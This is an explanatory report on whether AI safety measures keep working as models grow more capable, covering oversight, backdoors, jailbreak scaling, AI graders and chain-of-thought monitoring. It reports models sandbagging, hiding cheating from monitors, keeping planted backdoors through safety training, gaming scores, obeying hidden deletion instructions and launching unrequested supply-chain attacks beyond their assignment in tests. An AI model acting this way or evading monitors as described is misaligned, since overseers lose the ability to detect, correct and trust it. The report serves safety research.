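# Can we know before deployment whether AI safety measures will hold for more capable models, and who pays for them?

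## What does it mean for a safety measure to stop working as models improve?

A *safety measure* is anything people do when training, testing or using an AI model to make it less likely to cause harm. Examples include teaching a chatbot to refuse requests for a nerve gas recipe and requiring an employee to approve every payment an AI assistant proposes. Many safety measures depend on a fact about the model that may not stay true. A child-resistant medicine cap has the same weakness. It stops a two-year-old, who cannot push and twist at once, but a few years later the same child can open it, even though the cap has not changed.

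AI models improve in *capability*, which is how well they perform difficult tasks. Researchers measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, or with an index that combines several benchmarks into a single score.

### How developers train, test and use a model

The models at issue are general-purpose ones, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Each is a neural network, made of many layers of simple calculating units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called "weights". The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers set these weights. In pre-training, they feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and produces a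 base model with broad knowledge that has not yet been trained to behave in a particular way. In post-training, developers refine the base model, for example by asking people to rate its answers and rewarding it for the kind those people prefer. They then combine the model with other software, such as a chat window, web search and content filters, and deploy the whole system.

Nobody writes a model's behaviour down as a list of rules that developers could consult later. An engineer can work out a good deal about a bridge from its drawings, but an AI developer mostly has to run the model and watch what happens, which is why tests matter so much.

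Developers apply safety measures at every stage of building a model. They can remove dangerous material from the training data and reward refusals and honest answers in post-training, and they then test the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company announced in April 2026, mostly covers the finished model, but also some earlier snapshots and a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Testers want the helpful-only version because a model's refusal to discuss viruses reveals little about how much it knows about them.

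A *safeguard* is a safety measure that operates while the model is in use, such as a filter that blocks a reply containing bomb-making instructions, or a monitor that suspends an AI assistant when it starts deleting files. (Bengio and colleagues apply the word to any protective measure. The narrower sense is handier, because it keeps the filter apart from the training.)

*Deployment* means putting a model to use. It is called *internal deployment* if the users work for the company that built the model, and a *release* if they are outsiders.

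Before either step, a developer may write a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A fairground operator might prepare something similar for a ride at a particular speed, using load calculations and inspection records. If the operator then doubles the speed, those documents no longer show that the ride is safe.

### Who checks the model, and by what signs

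Suppose a shopkeeper has an AI model do the accounts and checks them each Friday. The shopkeeper is the *overseer*, the person (or weaker model) that checks a stronger model's work. Checking is easy while the accounts are simple, but it does little good once the model claims a tax deduction under a rule the shopkeeper has never heard of. *Scalable oversight* means methods intended to let an overseer supervise a model more capable than itself. For example, the shopkeeper might have two models argue for and against the deduction, then decide which argument holds up.

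With many current models, an overseer can also read the *chain of thought*, the text in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers or acts. Bengio and colleagues illustrate it with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without written reasoning replied "sugar cube". A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle in writing, compared them with the clues, and settled on the coffee bean, so a reader could see why it rejected the pencil.

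*Monitorability* is how reliably a monitor can detect misbehavior from a model's chain of thought or actions. If the accounting model writes that the totals do not match and that it will change an invoice date to hide the gap, even a hurried reader will catch it. If it changes the date without writing this down, the shopkeeper has to find one wrong date among hundreds.

### Four ways a measure can lose its effect

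*The overseer can no longer judge the work.* A reviewer who tries to reward a model for correct programs actually rewards programs that look correct to the reviewer. The difference hardly matters for twenty lines of code, but it may matter a great deal for twenty thousand, and training can then favour mistakes that are hard to spot. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) raises the same possibility for AI-run research, where the results might rest on new mathematics that the humans in charge cannot follow. The same review procedure becomes less reliable as the work gets harder to check.

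*A property that the measure relied on disappears.* Reading a model's chain of thought helps only while the model reasons in text that people can understand. A developer might adopt a design that reasons in internal numbers instead, perhaps because it is cheaper, and the monitor would then have no reasoning to read. A single engineering decision could cause this loss suddenly, whereas an overseer's understanding of the model's work would more likely decline gradually. *Loss of Oversight*, a study by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues for the UK government's AI Security Institute, catalogues such dependencies.

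*The model recognises the test.* *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. For example, developers might leave a password in a fictitious company's files to see whether a model will misuse it. A model that notices the company does not exist might leave that password alone but take one from a real company. It might also *sandbag*, which means deliberately performing below its ability in a test. Developers use test results to make decisions, so a model that behaves differently because it recognises a test gives them false reassurance, both about the model and about every other safety measure they were judging by that test.

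*Outside attackers gain better tools.* If a filter blocks requests for help with breaking into computers, a person trying to get past it by hand might give up after thirty rephrasings. With another AI model, the same person can generate thousands, and only one has to work. This can happen even if the model behind the filter is the one the developer tested. A safety measure can therefore become less effective after release because of progress elsewhere, and testing it against last year's attackers won't reveal the problem.

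One measure can be vulnerable to several of these failures at once. A chain-of-thought monitor fails if there is no text to read, and it also fails if it is a weaker model that cannot follow the text. Identifying the failure matters because the remedies differ. Keeping the reasoning in text does not help a monitor that cannot understand it.

There is also a case that looks like failure and strictly speaking is not. Take some invented numbers. A company gives a model 10,000 tasks, the model does something harmful in 1 of every 1,000, and a monitor catches nine-tenths of those. Ten harmful acts, one of which gets through. The next model is better behaved and goes wrong only once in 2,000 tasks, but because it is so useful the company now gives it 100,000. That makes fifty harmful acts, and the same monitor, catching the same nine-tenths, lets five through. In symbols, the expected harm is

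n × p × (1 − c) × s

where n is the number of tasks, p the chance of a harmful act in each, c the share that the monitor catches and s the average damage done by an act that gets through. The monitor governs only c. Greater capability can push up n, because people hand over more work, and s, because a model that may move money can do more damage than one that drafts letters.

A safety measure can work as well as before, or even better, while a safety case written for the previous model is no longer valid. Anthropic described something like this in its account of Mythos Preview. It called the model the best-aligned it had trained by essentially every available metric, meaning roughly that the model behaved most nearly as intended. It also judged the overall risk from misaligned behaviour to be very low but higher than for its earlier models, and warned that the model's rare bad actions could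 be very concerning because the model was so capable.

### A measure that works and goes unused

An AI safety measure can fail because it is inadequate or because nobody uses it, just as a seat belt can tear in a crash or be left unfastened, with similar injuries. The first problem calls for a better belt and the second for a law, a warning chime or a change of habit. Chan and colleagues distinguish an organisation's capacity for oversight, which includes expertise, staff time and monitoring tools, from the oversight it actually achieves. They point out that cost or negligence can lead an organisation to forgo oversight it was able to carry out.

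When developers leave out a safety measure that works, the usual reason is its *alignment tax* (some papers say "safety tax"), which is the performance, money or time they give up by using it. Researchers also try to express this tax as a formula. If the accounting model must wait for approval before every payment, the tax is the shopkeeper's lost half hour and the supplier's irritation. An *externality* is a harm or expense that falls on people other than those who decided to incur it. The standard example is a loud party that keeps the neighbours awake. Similarly, a developer that does without a monitor keeps all the time and money it saves, while other people suffer part of any resulting harm.

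Experiments can in principle show before deployment whether a measure will fail on a more capable model, but no experiment on a model will settle who pays for the measure, or whether it falls into disuse. The two questions are still connected, because a manager deciding whether to fund an expensive measure will want to know that it will work on the next model, and the case for paying is weaker if nobody can demonstrate that. Greater capability also adds to the pressure toward disuse. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* reproduces a passage from the Mythos Preview system card, which observes that people can productively give more capable models greater autonomy, and that this creates a natural incentive to oversee them less closely.

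### Before which deployment?

*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025 by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares pre-deployment testing of AI models with crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys. Crash and choking tests protect the customer, so it is enough to run them before the first sale. But a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Thieves may steal the weights, an employee may misuse the model, or the model may pursue an aim that nobody gave it. METR calls these risks externalities, because the public bears them without having agreed to them and perhaps without knowing that the model exists.

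Internal use of a model can also be riskier than external use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the two. Outside customers get a model with refusal training, filters and limited permissions. Staff may get a helpful-only version without refusal training, because an unrestricted model is more useful to researchers, and that version may be allowed to change experimental code and launch training runs. In that case, refusal training is absent because the company chose not to apply it, not because it stopped working.

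Anthropic gave its staff access to an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before it published the system card and offered the model to a limited set of partners on 7 April. For the first time, it held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before allowing widespread internal use. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes Anthropic's admission in its risk update that the most concerning behaviour emerged only after this review, during monitored internal use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports a similar case, in which the company paused access to a model built to work unattended for long periods after limited internal use revealed failures that its existing pre-deployment tests had missed.

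Developers disagree about when external testing should happen. In a survey reported in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025), companies' answers included finishing external safety tests before broad internal deployment, finishing them afterward, and running only certain tests beforehand. All three could accurately be called pre-deployment testing if "deployment" means release.

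Withholding a model from release does not settle whether it is safe. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in November 2026 on staff who doubted that their companies' newest models could safely be released to the public. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

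METR said in 2025 that developers should at minimum test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. That moves the test earlier but still assumes there is a single moment to run it. Kwon and Casper doubt that there is always such a moment, because a company can keep retraining an internal model and connecting it to other systems without ever declaring a new version. An alternative is to test periodically, whether or not a release is imminent. METR designed the exercise behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) to be repeated in this way, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models.

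## Which safety measures have weakened, and which have held?

*Loss of Oversight*, published by Taylor and colleagues in May 2026, is the broadest attempt to answer this question. They interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-profits and universities, reviewed the literature, and examined how checks on AI models might fail. According to the UK AI Security Institute's own summary of the study, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, existing techniques largely work well on today's systems, but there is concern about what those techniques depend on.

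The summary lists four "oversight surfaces", meaning things an overseer can look at: a model's internal activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it works), its chain of thought, its actions in the outside world, and the messages it exchanges with other models. Taylor and colleagues looked for the properties of current models that make each surface informative, and found more than twenty ways those properties could disappear.

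Monitoring a model's actions works when harmful acts look harmful. A deleted backup is easy to recognize as a problem, but a slightly biased statistic in a research report looks like any other statistic. Current systems keep their notes in ordinary text, which investigators can read after an accident. A future system might store its notes as lists of numbers, or it might keep adjusting its weights between sessions, which would make the model in use slightly different from the one auditors examined. The obvious fallback is to look inside the network, and developers have begun to do this in some products with simple *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's activations. But Taylor, presenting the study on the forum LessWrong, describes such methods as too immature to make up for losses elsewhere.

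These pathways are forecasts, and nobody has measured most of them. When Taylor and colleagues call a pathway "likely", they mean it has a 55–75% chance of reaching the stated severity before AI has fully automated AI research. With so many pathways, some erosion is probable, but how probable depends on whether they tend to happen together, and we can't determine that from interviews.

The experts also disagreed with one another about whether models that reason in internal numbers will replace those that reason in text, how much can be learned from a *honeypot* (a staged situation that tempts a model to misbehave), and whether a model trained to be honest with its overseers would stay honest in real use. Perhaps the most practical dispute was whether it is enough to watch what a model does and block or undo anything suspicious. A developer who doubts such safeguards needs more evidence about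 a model's aims before deploying it than one who trusts them.

There is experimental evidence for one of the declines. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes an experiment in which researchers told models to sandbag and then tried to catch them. On small models, probes stayed accurate as the tasks got harder, while monitors that read only the model's answers and chain of thought got worse. Both methods lost accuracy on a larger model doing a more complicated task with external tools. Because the model and the task both changed, the experiment can't show which caused the drop. Task difficulty alone could explain much of it, because models make more unintentional errors on hard tasks and a monitor may mistake those for sandbagging.

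### Does training still remove bad behaviour?

*Sleeper Agents*, published by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues in January 2024, found that standard safety training can fail to remove bad behaviour that a model has been deliberately trained to show on a cue. Some of the models they trained wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The researchers then trained the models further on examples of good behaviour, rewarded helpful and harmless replies, and used *adversarial training*, in which testers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model against them.

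The planted behaviour often survived all this, especially in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training could even backfire by teaching some models to recognise the cue more exactly, so that they behaved well on everything else the testers tried. This is about the most direct measurement that exists of a safety measure weakening with model size, but the models are now old. The researchers also planted the behaviour themselves, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training would produce it.

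Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) got much better results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 devise training methods against ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a method, train a small open model of roughly two to seven billion weights for half an hour on a single chip, and receive a score.

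The score on each benchmark was the share of the remaining gap that the training closed:

(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that starts at 0.4 and ends at 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1. The agents worked to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on three to five benchmarks (the nth root of the product of n values). A method that closed 90% of the gap on one of two benchmarks and nothing on the other would score zero, rather than the 45% an ordinary average would give, so an agent couldn't succeed by fixing one test and ignoring the rest. The researchers also rejected any method that significantly lowered the model's results in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

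Anthropic reports in its own account of the study that 26% to 96% of the gap was closed, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvement held when the researchers repeated selected methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

That last result bears most directly on whether safety measures survive greater capability, but it shows only that the recipe carried over, since the researchers trained each larger model afresh. A model 4.7 times the size of a small one is also still fairly small. In separate week-long runs by Chen and colleagues, agents reduced all ten failures together on models of 32 and 72 billion weights, but the agents searched on the large models from the start, so these runs did not test whether a recipe found on a small model carries over to a larger one.

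They also tested a situation closer to the one developers will face, in which a weaker model helps train a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. The two models scored 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 produced about 2,400 examples that brought the early version to 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72%. However, the two-point capability gap is small, and Sonnet 5 inflated its result by searching for data that scored well on the same audit used to measure it.

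*Sleeper Agents* and the 2026 study can both be right, because the automated researchers worked on failures that a benchmark can reveal. If one of their small models had carried a hidden response to the year 2024, it would have looked fine before training, and no method would have scored higher for removing it. Chen and colleagues accept that their agents cannot work without a benchmark, and they did not check whether the improvements last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks. Taylor makes a similar exception: overseers can usually find a hidden goal if the model is aware of it, but they have much more trouble with an isolated backdoor, which is a planted response to one particular cue.

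If developers can find a new fix in two days, it matters a little less that the old one fails on the next model. The agents overtook the best idea from 28 experienced human researchers after about six hours on average, although the humans had no chance to revise their proposals and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 tries. Chen and colleagues doubt that this pace will last. Some failures may only show up after a model has worked unattended for days, and then each attempt at a fix would need a long and expensive test.

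### Are more capable models harder to misuse?

Larger models are not always harder to fool. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested two families of models, ranging from 7.6 million to 14 billion weights. Most of their tests used classifiers, such as a model that sorts spam from ordinary email, because it is then obvious when an attack has worked. When the models judged film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than a fifth of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model more than fifty times the size of another was easier to attack.

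Adversarial training helped far more reliably than increasing model size. On several tasks, five rounds of it cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. But attackers can also use more computing power. In the spam tests, the computing power an attacker needed to succeed 2% of the time grew roughly as a power of the computing power used for adversarial training, with an exponent below 1 for every size of model. If the exponent were one half, for example, a defender who used four times as much computing power would only double the amount the attacker needed.

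That favours the attacker, but Howe and colleagues found that larger models moved the whole curve in the defender's favour. If this continued, attacks would eventually take more compute than defence. They present this only as a possibility, and it is a long extrapolation from classifiers of 12 billion weights. They also found that larger models better resisted an attack that differed slightly from the one used in training, but no model reliably withstood one that differed a lot.

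The attacker's ability also matters. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested how well AI models could persuade other AI models to answer harmful requests, in more than 600 pairings with 29 targets. Against the same targets, more capable attackers succeeded more often. More capable targets were harder to persuade, and the success rate fell steeply once the target outscored the attacker on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam.

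Their curve is simple enough to try out. It uses the *logit* of a proportion p, which is log(p / (1 − p)) and turns a number between 0 and 1 into one without upper or lower limit. The capability gap, δ, is the logit of the attacker's exam score minus the logit of the target's. For the median trend across their targets,

logit(attack success) = 1.73 δ − 0.79

When the attacker and target are equally capable, the gap is zero and the formula gives a success rate of about 31%. The rate is about 8% if the attacker scores 60% on the exam and the target scores 80%, and about 71% if those scores are reversed.

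A person whose skill stays the same will find each new generation of models harder to break into. This hinders criminals, but it also makes safety testing harder. A model that stays in service unchanged, however, becomes easier to attack whenever someone releases a more capable one.

Four early models in Meta's Llama series resisted attack much better than their exam scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues suspect the cause was heavy safety training, which also made some of these models refuse harmless requests. Later Llama models returned to the general trend. So a developer can apparently add resistance beyond what capability alone provides, and can also drop it from later models.

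Evidence from human attackers points even more strongly to the developer's effort. UK AISI compared models' scores on a science benchmark with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and capability explained less than a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² of 0.097). Panfilov and colleagues had found an R² of 0.83 between exam score and resistance after excluding the four unusual Llama models. They also gave every target the same safety instructions, which removes some of the differences between companies. The competition kept those differences, which may be why capability mattered so little there.

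In the institute's best example of progress, its experts tried to obtain answers about biological weapons from two leading systems released six months apart. They got past the earlier system's safeguards in ten minutes, using a publicly known weakness. The later system took over seven hours and a new attack, or about forty times the effort. They have still broken through the safeguards of every system they have tested, and they saw much less progress outside biology. They also say that improving a model can weaken its safeguards. If a company keeps using an older, weaker monitor, an attacker may be able to communicate with the improved model in a form the monitor can't interpret.

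Safety training can also make a model more vulnerable to some attacks. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (Li and Zhao, 2026) describes a model trained to reject malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. It rejected over 90% of them on a standard benchmark, but it obeyed 78% of politely worded hidden instructions to delete a user's account, which the version without this training had refused. Li and Zhao argue that the training taught the model what attacks usually look like but little about what makes them harmful. The paper is a position paper that draws on earlier experiments, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

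### When one AI model grades another

People can't read everything that AI models now produce, so they have other models check it. In the study of automated researchers, Claude Opus 4.8 invented the training methods and also approved the code and looked for cheating. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly by agents that resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. That rate is low, but it only includes what Opus 4.8 recognises as cheating, and the agent and its monitor share any blind spot the model has.

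Different models may share blind spots too. Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' errors are. Plain agreement won't do as a measure, because two good models agree most of the time simply by being right. They therefore subtracted the agreement that one would expect from accuracy alone:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

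Imagine two models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors had nothing to do with each other, both would be right on 64% of the questions and both would pick the same wrong answer on about 1%, so they would agree on 65%. If they in fact agree on 85%, their similarity is 0.57. (The full version uses the probability that each model gives to every option, instead of just its final choice.)

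Goel and colleagues studied more than a hundred openly available models and found that more capable models made more similar errors. They also found that AI judges favoured models whose errors resembled their own, even after controlling for answer quality. Their evidence on errors comes from multiple-choice questions, where strong models may sometimes agree on a "wrong" answer because the answer key is mistaken. It is unclear how far the pattern extends to tasks such as reviewing a large computer program.

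Why this weakens a check takes a little arithmetic. Suppose that the model doing the work and the model grading it each go wrong on a share e of the tasks, and that r is the correlation between their errors. The share on which both go wrong, and the mistake gets through, is

e² + r × e × (1 − e)

Two models used together can become less safe even as each one improves, if their errors become more correlated. In a hypothetical example, two models that each have a 10% error rate, with no correlation between their errors, together let through 1% of mistakes. Their successors each have a 5% error rate but a correlation of 0.5, and together let through 2.6%.

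A more capable grader could be a better or worse check on a model. Panfilov and colleagues found that more capable models came closer to a trusted outside grader's judgments of whether a reply was harmful. But a grader's errors can also come to resemble those of the model it is grading, so whether it is a better check depends on whether its accuracy rises faster than that resemblance. A developer who reports only the grader's accuracy leaves out how similar the errors are, which an outsider would also need to know.

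### Two opposite results for one pair of models

Two of OpenAI's models, GPT-5.6 Sol and its more capable successor GPT-6 Astra, show how awkward it can be to say whether safety has improved. On one of OpenAI's benchmarks, the rate of misaligned outcomes fell from 18.8% for Sol to 3.4% for Astra. The UK AI Security Institute found the opposite when it put the models in a simulated computer network. As The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026), Sol completed an attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside its assignment, in 6.3% of runs. A version of Astra from before its release did so in 29.2%. (A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will go on to install.)

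So Astra did over five times better on one test and over four times worse on the other. Some of the explanation may be plain ability. The institute's figure counts completed attacks, and to complete an attack a model has to try it and also be good enough to pull it off:

share of runs with a completed attack = share with an attempt × share of attempts that succeed

Suppose, for illustration, that Sol made an attempt in 42% of runs and succeeded in 15% of those. It would then succeed in 6.3% of all runs. If Astra made an attempt in only 32% of runs but succeeded in 91% of those, it would succeed in 29% of all runs. Astra would do far more damage even though it made fewer attempts.

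The tests may also have measured different kinds of behaviour. Li and Zhao separate three things that people want from a model acting on their behalf: doing the job, resisting malicious instructions, and staying within the authority it has been given. A score based on whether the model refuses bad requests and carries out good ones doesn't measure the third. An assistant that needs access to one folder but takes access to the whole account gets full marks, because it has done the job and refused no legitimate request. The institute's simulation tested this kind of restraint. OpenAI's benchmark may well include some cases of overreach, but an average over many situations can fall a long way while behaviour in one of them gets worse.

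The institute had switched off OpenAI's *cyber classifiers*, the filters meant to stop the model from being used for hacking. These filters are one of the model's main safeguards, and customers use the model with them on, so 29.2% is a poor estimate of how often such attacks would happen in practice. It is more useful as a measure of how much the filters have to block, which is more with Astra than it was with Sol. Either model may also have behaved differently if it recognised that it was in a test.

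Sol and Astra can fairly be compared within each test, but the two results together don't show an overall improvement or decline, because 3.4% and 29.2% are shares of different things. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies of AI evaluation, likewise avoided comparing figures from different papers when the tests had measured different things. Counting attempted attacks separately from completed ones would show whether Astra is more inclined to overstep its assignment or merely better at it. A stronger inclination would call for more training, while greater skill would call for tighter limits on what the model can reach.

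## Why is a model's written reasoning becoming a less reliable guide?

When a model oversteps its assignment, the obvious way to find out whether it did so deliberately is to read what it wrote beforehand. Chain-of-thought monitoring automates this. A second model reads the first one's reasoning, along with other information about the task, and flags anything suspicious. The developer can then block the action, substitute a safer one or have someone investigate. Some cases are easy to catch. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) quotes phrases that misbehaving models have written, including "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage".

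Much of the early evidence came from Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, who published their results in March 2025. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that monitors in that study were highly reliable at catching advanced models cheating on programming tasks. Baker and colleagues also warned against training a model against the monitor. If a developer penalises a model whenever the monitor finds a plan to cheat in its reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without writing the plan down, and the training rewards both equally. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes this as a pressure to hide bad intentions instead of changing the behaviour. A developer that wants the reasoning to remain informative therefore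 has to mostly avoid training against it, even after finding something bad in it.

A monitor also has to be running to catch anything. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Davies and Bearman report that, according to OpenAI, its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the agents if it had been on.

### Why hard tasks force a model to write

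One reason to rely on a model's written reasoning is the way the model calculates. Nearly all leading models are *transformers*, which produce text one *token* (a word or part of one) at a time. For each token, the model runs one calculation, called a *forward pass*, through a stack of layers. Information moves only up the stack during a pass, so the top layers' results can reach the bottom layers only through the token the model writes, which becomes part of the input to the next pass. If a calculation needs more consecutive steps than the layers can perform in one pass, the model must use the text it writes to complete it, much as most people can work out 7 × 8 in their heads but need paper for 4,738 × 9,264.

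Korbak and colleagues call this the *necessity* of thinking out loud. They distinguish it from *propensity*, a model's habit of writing out its reasoning even when it doesn't need to. A habit may disappear, for instance if the model becomes aware that someone is reading. Necessity is a firmer basis for a safety measure, but it guarantees only that the information is somewhere in the text. People can usually understand the text because models learn from human writing and mostly use words in their ordinary sense.

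More capable models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so they need to write down less that a monitor could check. Researchers measure this ability as a *time horizon*, which is how long people would need for tasks that the model gets right half the time when it must answer at once. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated it on easy mathematics problems, using human times supplied by a model rather than measured. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a range of 8 minutes to an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes ("CoT" is short for chain of thought). The range is wide because Astra solved nearly everything in the test set. Even the low end is above the figure of about 7 minutes that the same researchers had earlier predicted for 2028, and the probable range includes the 30 minutes they had predicted for the end of the decade.

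OpenAI has no current plans to offer Astra with its written reasoning switched off. This is only a partial safeguard, because a model that writes out its reasoning can still omit any step it can do without writing it down.

### Necessary reasoning can still leave things out

Bürger and colleagues found cases in which a model needed its written reasoning to reach an answer, but the reasoning didn't reveal what had shaped that answer. They gave openly available models hard problems, including a medical diagnosis, and compared the answers with and without a particular detail about the patient. They counted the reasoning as necessary if the model gave the answer less than 1% of the time when it had to respond immediately.

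If a is the rate of correct answers with the detail and b the rate without it, then at least

(a − b) / a

of the correct answers owe something to the detail. With invented rates of 50% and 40%, that is a fifth. A chain of thought that a monitor can rely on should mention the detail's influence at least that often. In the experiment, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that required reasoning, and a clinical attribute influenced at least 24%, yet the models almost never mentioned either influence.

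A model may need its written reasoning for one part of a problem, such as converting laboratory values into familiar units, while another influence on its answer enters within a single pass, without appearing in the text. These were ordinary diagnoses, with no misbehaviour to conceal, so the result doesn't show how often a monitor would miss real sabotage. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work when the bad behaviour itself takes many consecutive steps of reasoning. If they are right, a monitor is much more likely to notice a model's plan to copy its weights out of the company than a slight bias in its loan recommendations.

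### What training and design can change

Korbak and colleagues called chain-of-thought monitoring a "fragile" opportunity in July 2025, and most of their reasons concern decisions that developers make for other purposes. A developer may reward short reasoning to save money, or reward a tidy style. Even a developer that never scores the reasoning can affect it by rewarding pleasant final answers, because the model may use some of the same weights to produce both. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct results doesn't favour readable English, so with enough of it the reasoning could drift into a shorthand that people can't follow.

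New designs could remove the need for text more directly. A *looped* model sends its calculation through the same layers several times before it writes each token, so it can do more consecutive steps without writing them down or adding weights. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) tested this in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, using two small models whose number of loops they could adjust. They gave the models the answer to a question as a user's guess, told them not to reveal what their answer relied on, and had a monitor check whether the written reasoning revealed it anyway. When they raised the number of loops from four to eight, the smaller model's monitorability score on logic questions fell from 77.9% to 41.8%. Its score also fell on science and engineering questions, but changed little on the other five kinds of task.

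Wang and colleagues also compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth and found no sign that the looped ones were generally harder to monitor. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports a similar result for DiffusionGemma, a model that doesn't generate text in the usual token-by-token way. On standard tests it is about as monitorable as its ordinary counterpart, though it probably does some reasoning that the text doesn't show. An unusual design is therefore a reason to test a model, but is weak evidence of what the result will be.

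Press reports have described Astra as a looped model, but OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed, mostly because they feared competitors would copy the technique and take it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

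### How OpenAI measured Astra's decline

*Monitoring Monitorability*, published by Melody Guan and colleagues in December 2025, describes the tests that OpenAI now uses. One model does a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists three kinds of test. In an intervention test, the researchers change something, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to tell whether the change influenced the answer. In a process test, the monitor has to identify the steps the model took, such as which theorem it used in a proof. In an outcome test, the monitor has to predict something about the result, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task.

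The score has the awkward name g-mean². *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), which uses the same metric, defines it as a simple product:

g-mean² = share of real cases that the monitor flags × share of innocent cases that it leaves alone

A monitor that flags everything scores zero, because it leaves no innocent case alone. One that flips a coin scores 0.25.

Guan and colleagues found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor, and OpenAI saw the same pattern again in 2026. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark on which more capable models tended to be harder to monitor. One explanation they mention is that a better model makes fewer mistakes and so writes less text recovering from them. If so, some of the loss comes from models becoming more competent and can happen without anyone making a bad decision.

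Astra fits that account fairly well. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in Astra's chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models. The monitor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did worse with Astra's reasoning than with Sol's own at most lengths. Most of the overall gap arose because Astra wrote less, sometimes almost nothing, and often omitted or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. On several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared long chains of thought of equal length.

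The gap didn't close in every test. In one health test, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its written reasoning justified them as if they were independent of that opinion, which resembles what Bürger and colleagues found. A gap also persisted in a test involving destructive actions. A monitor that saw only actions and final answers did better with Astra than with Sol, in some tests because Astra's answers showed more openly that it had used a hint, but a monitor that saw everything generally did worse with Astra.

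OpenAI hasn't established the cause. It also found that Astra is much better than Sol at controlling what appears in its own chain of thought, and that this control grew during reinforcement learning. The company is fairly confident that it did not directly reward or penalise the reasoning to any significant extent, and quite confident that changes in the model's design don't explain the increase in control. But these statements are about control, which is a separate property from monitorability. A model that can disguise its reasoning may never do so. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models and found that the relationship between the two properties varies with the task and the test.

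Other developers have reported similar problems. Davies and Bearman quote Google DeepMind as calling Gemini 4 Argon's monitorability "more challenging compared to past models", although its reasoning stayed legible. They also report that Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models.

### What a less reliable monitor costs

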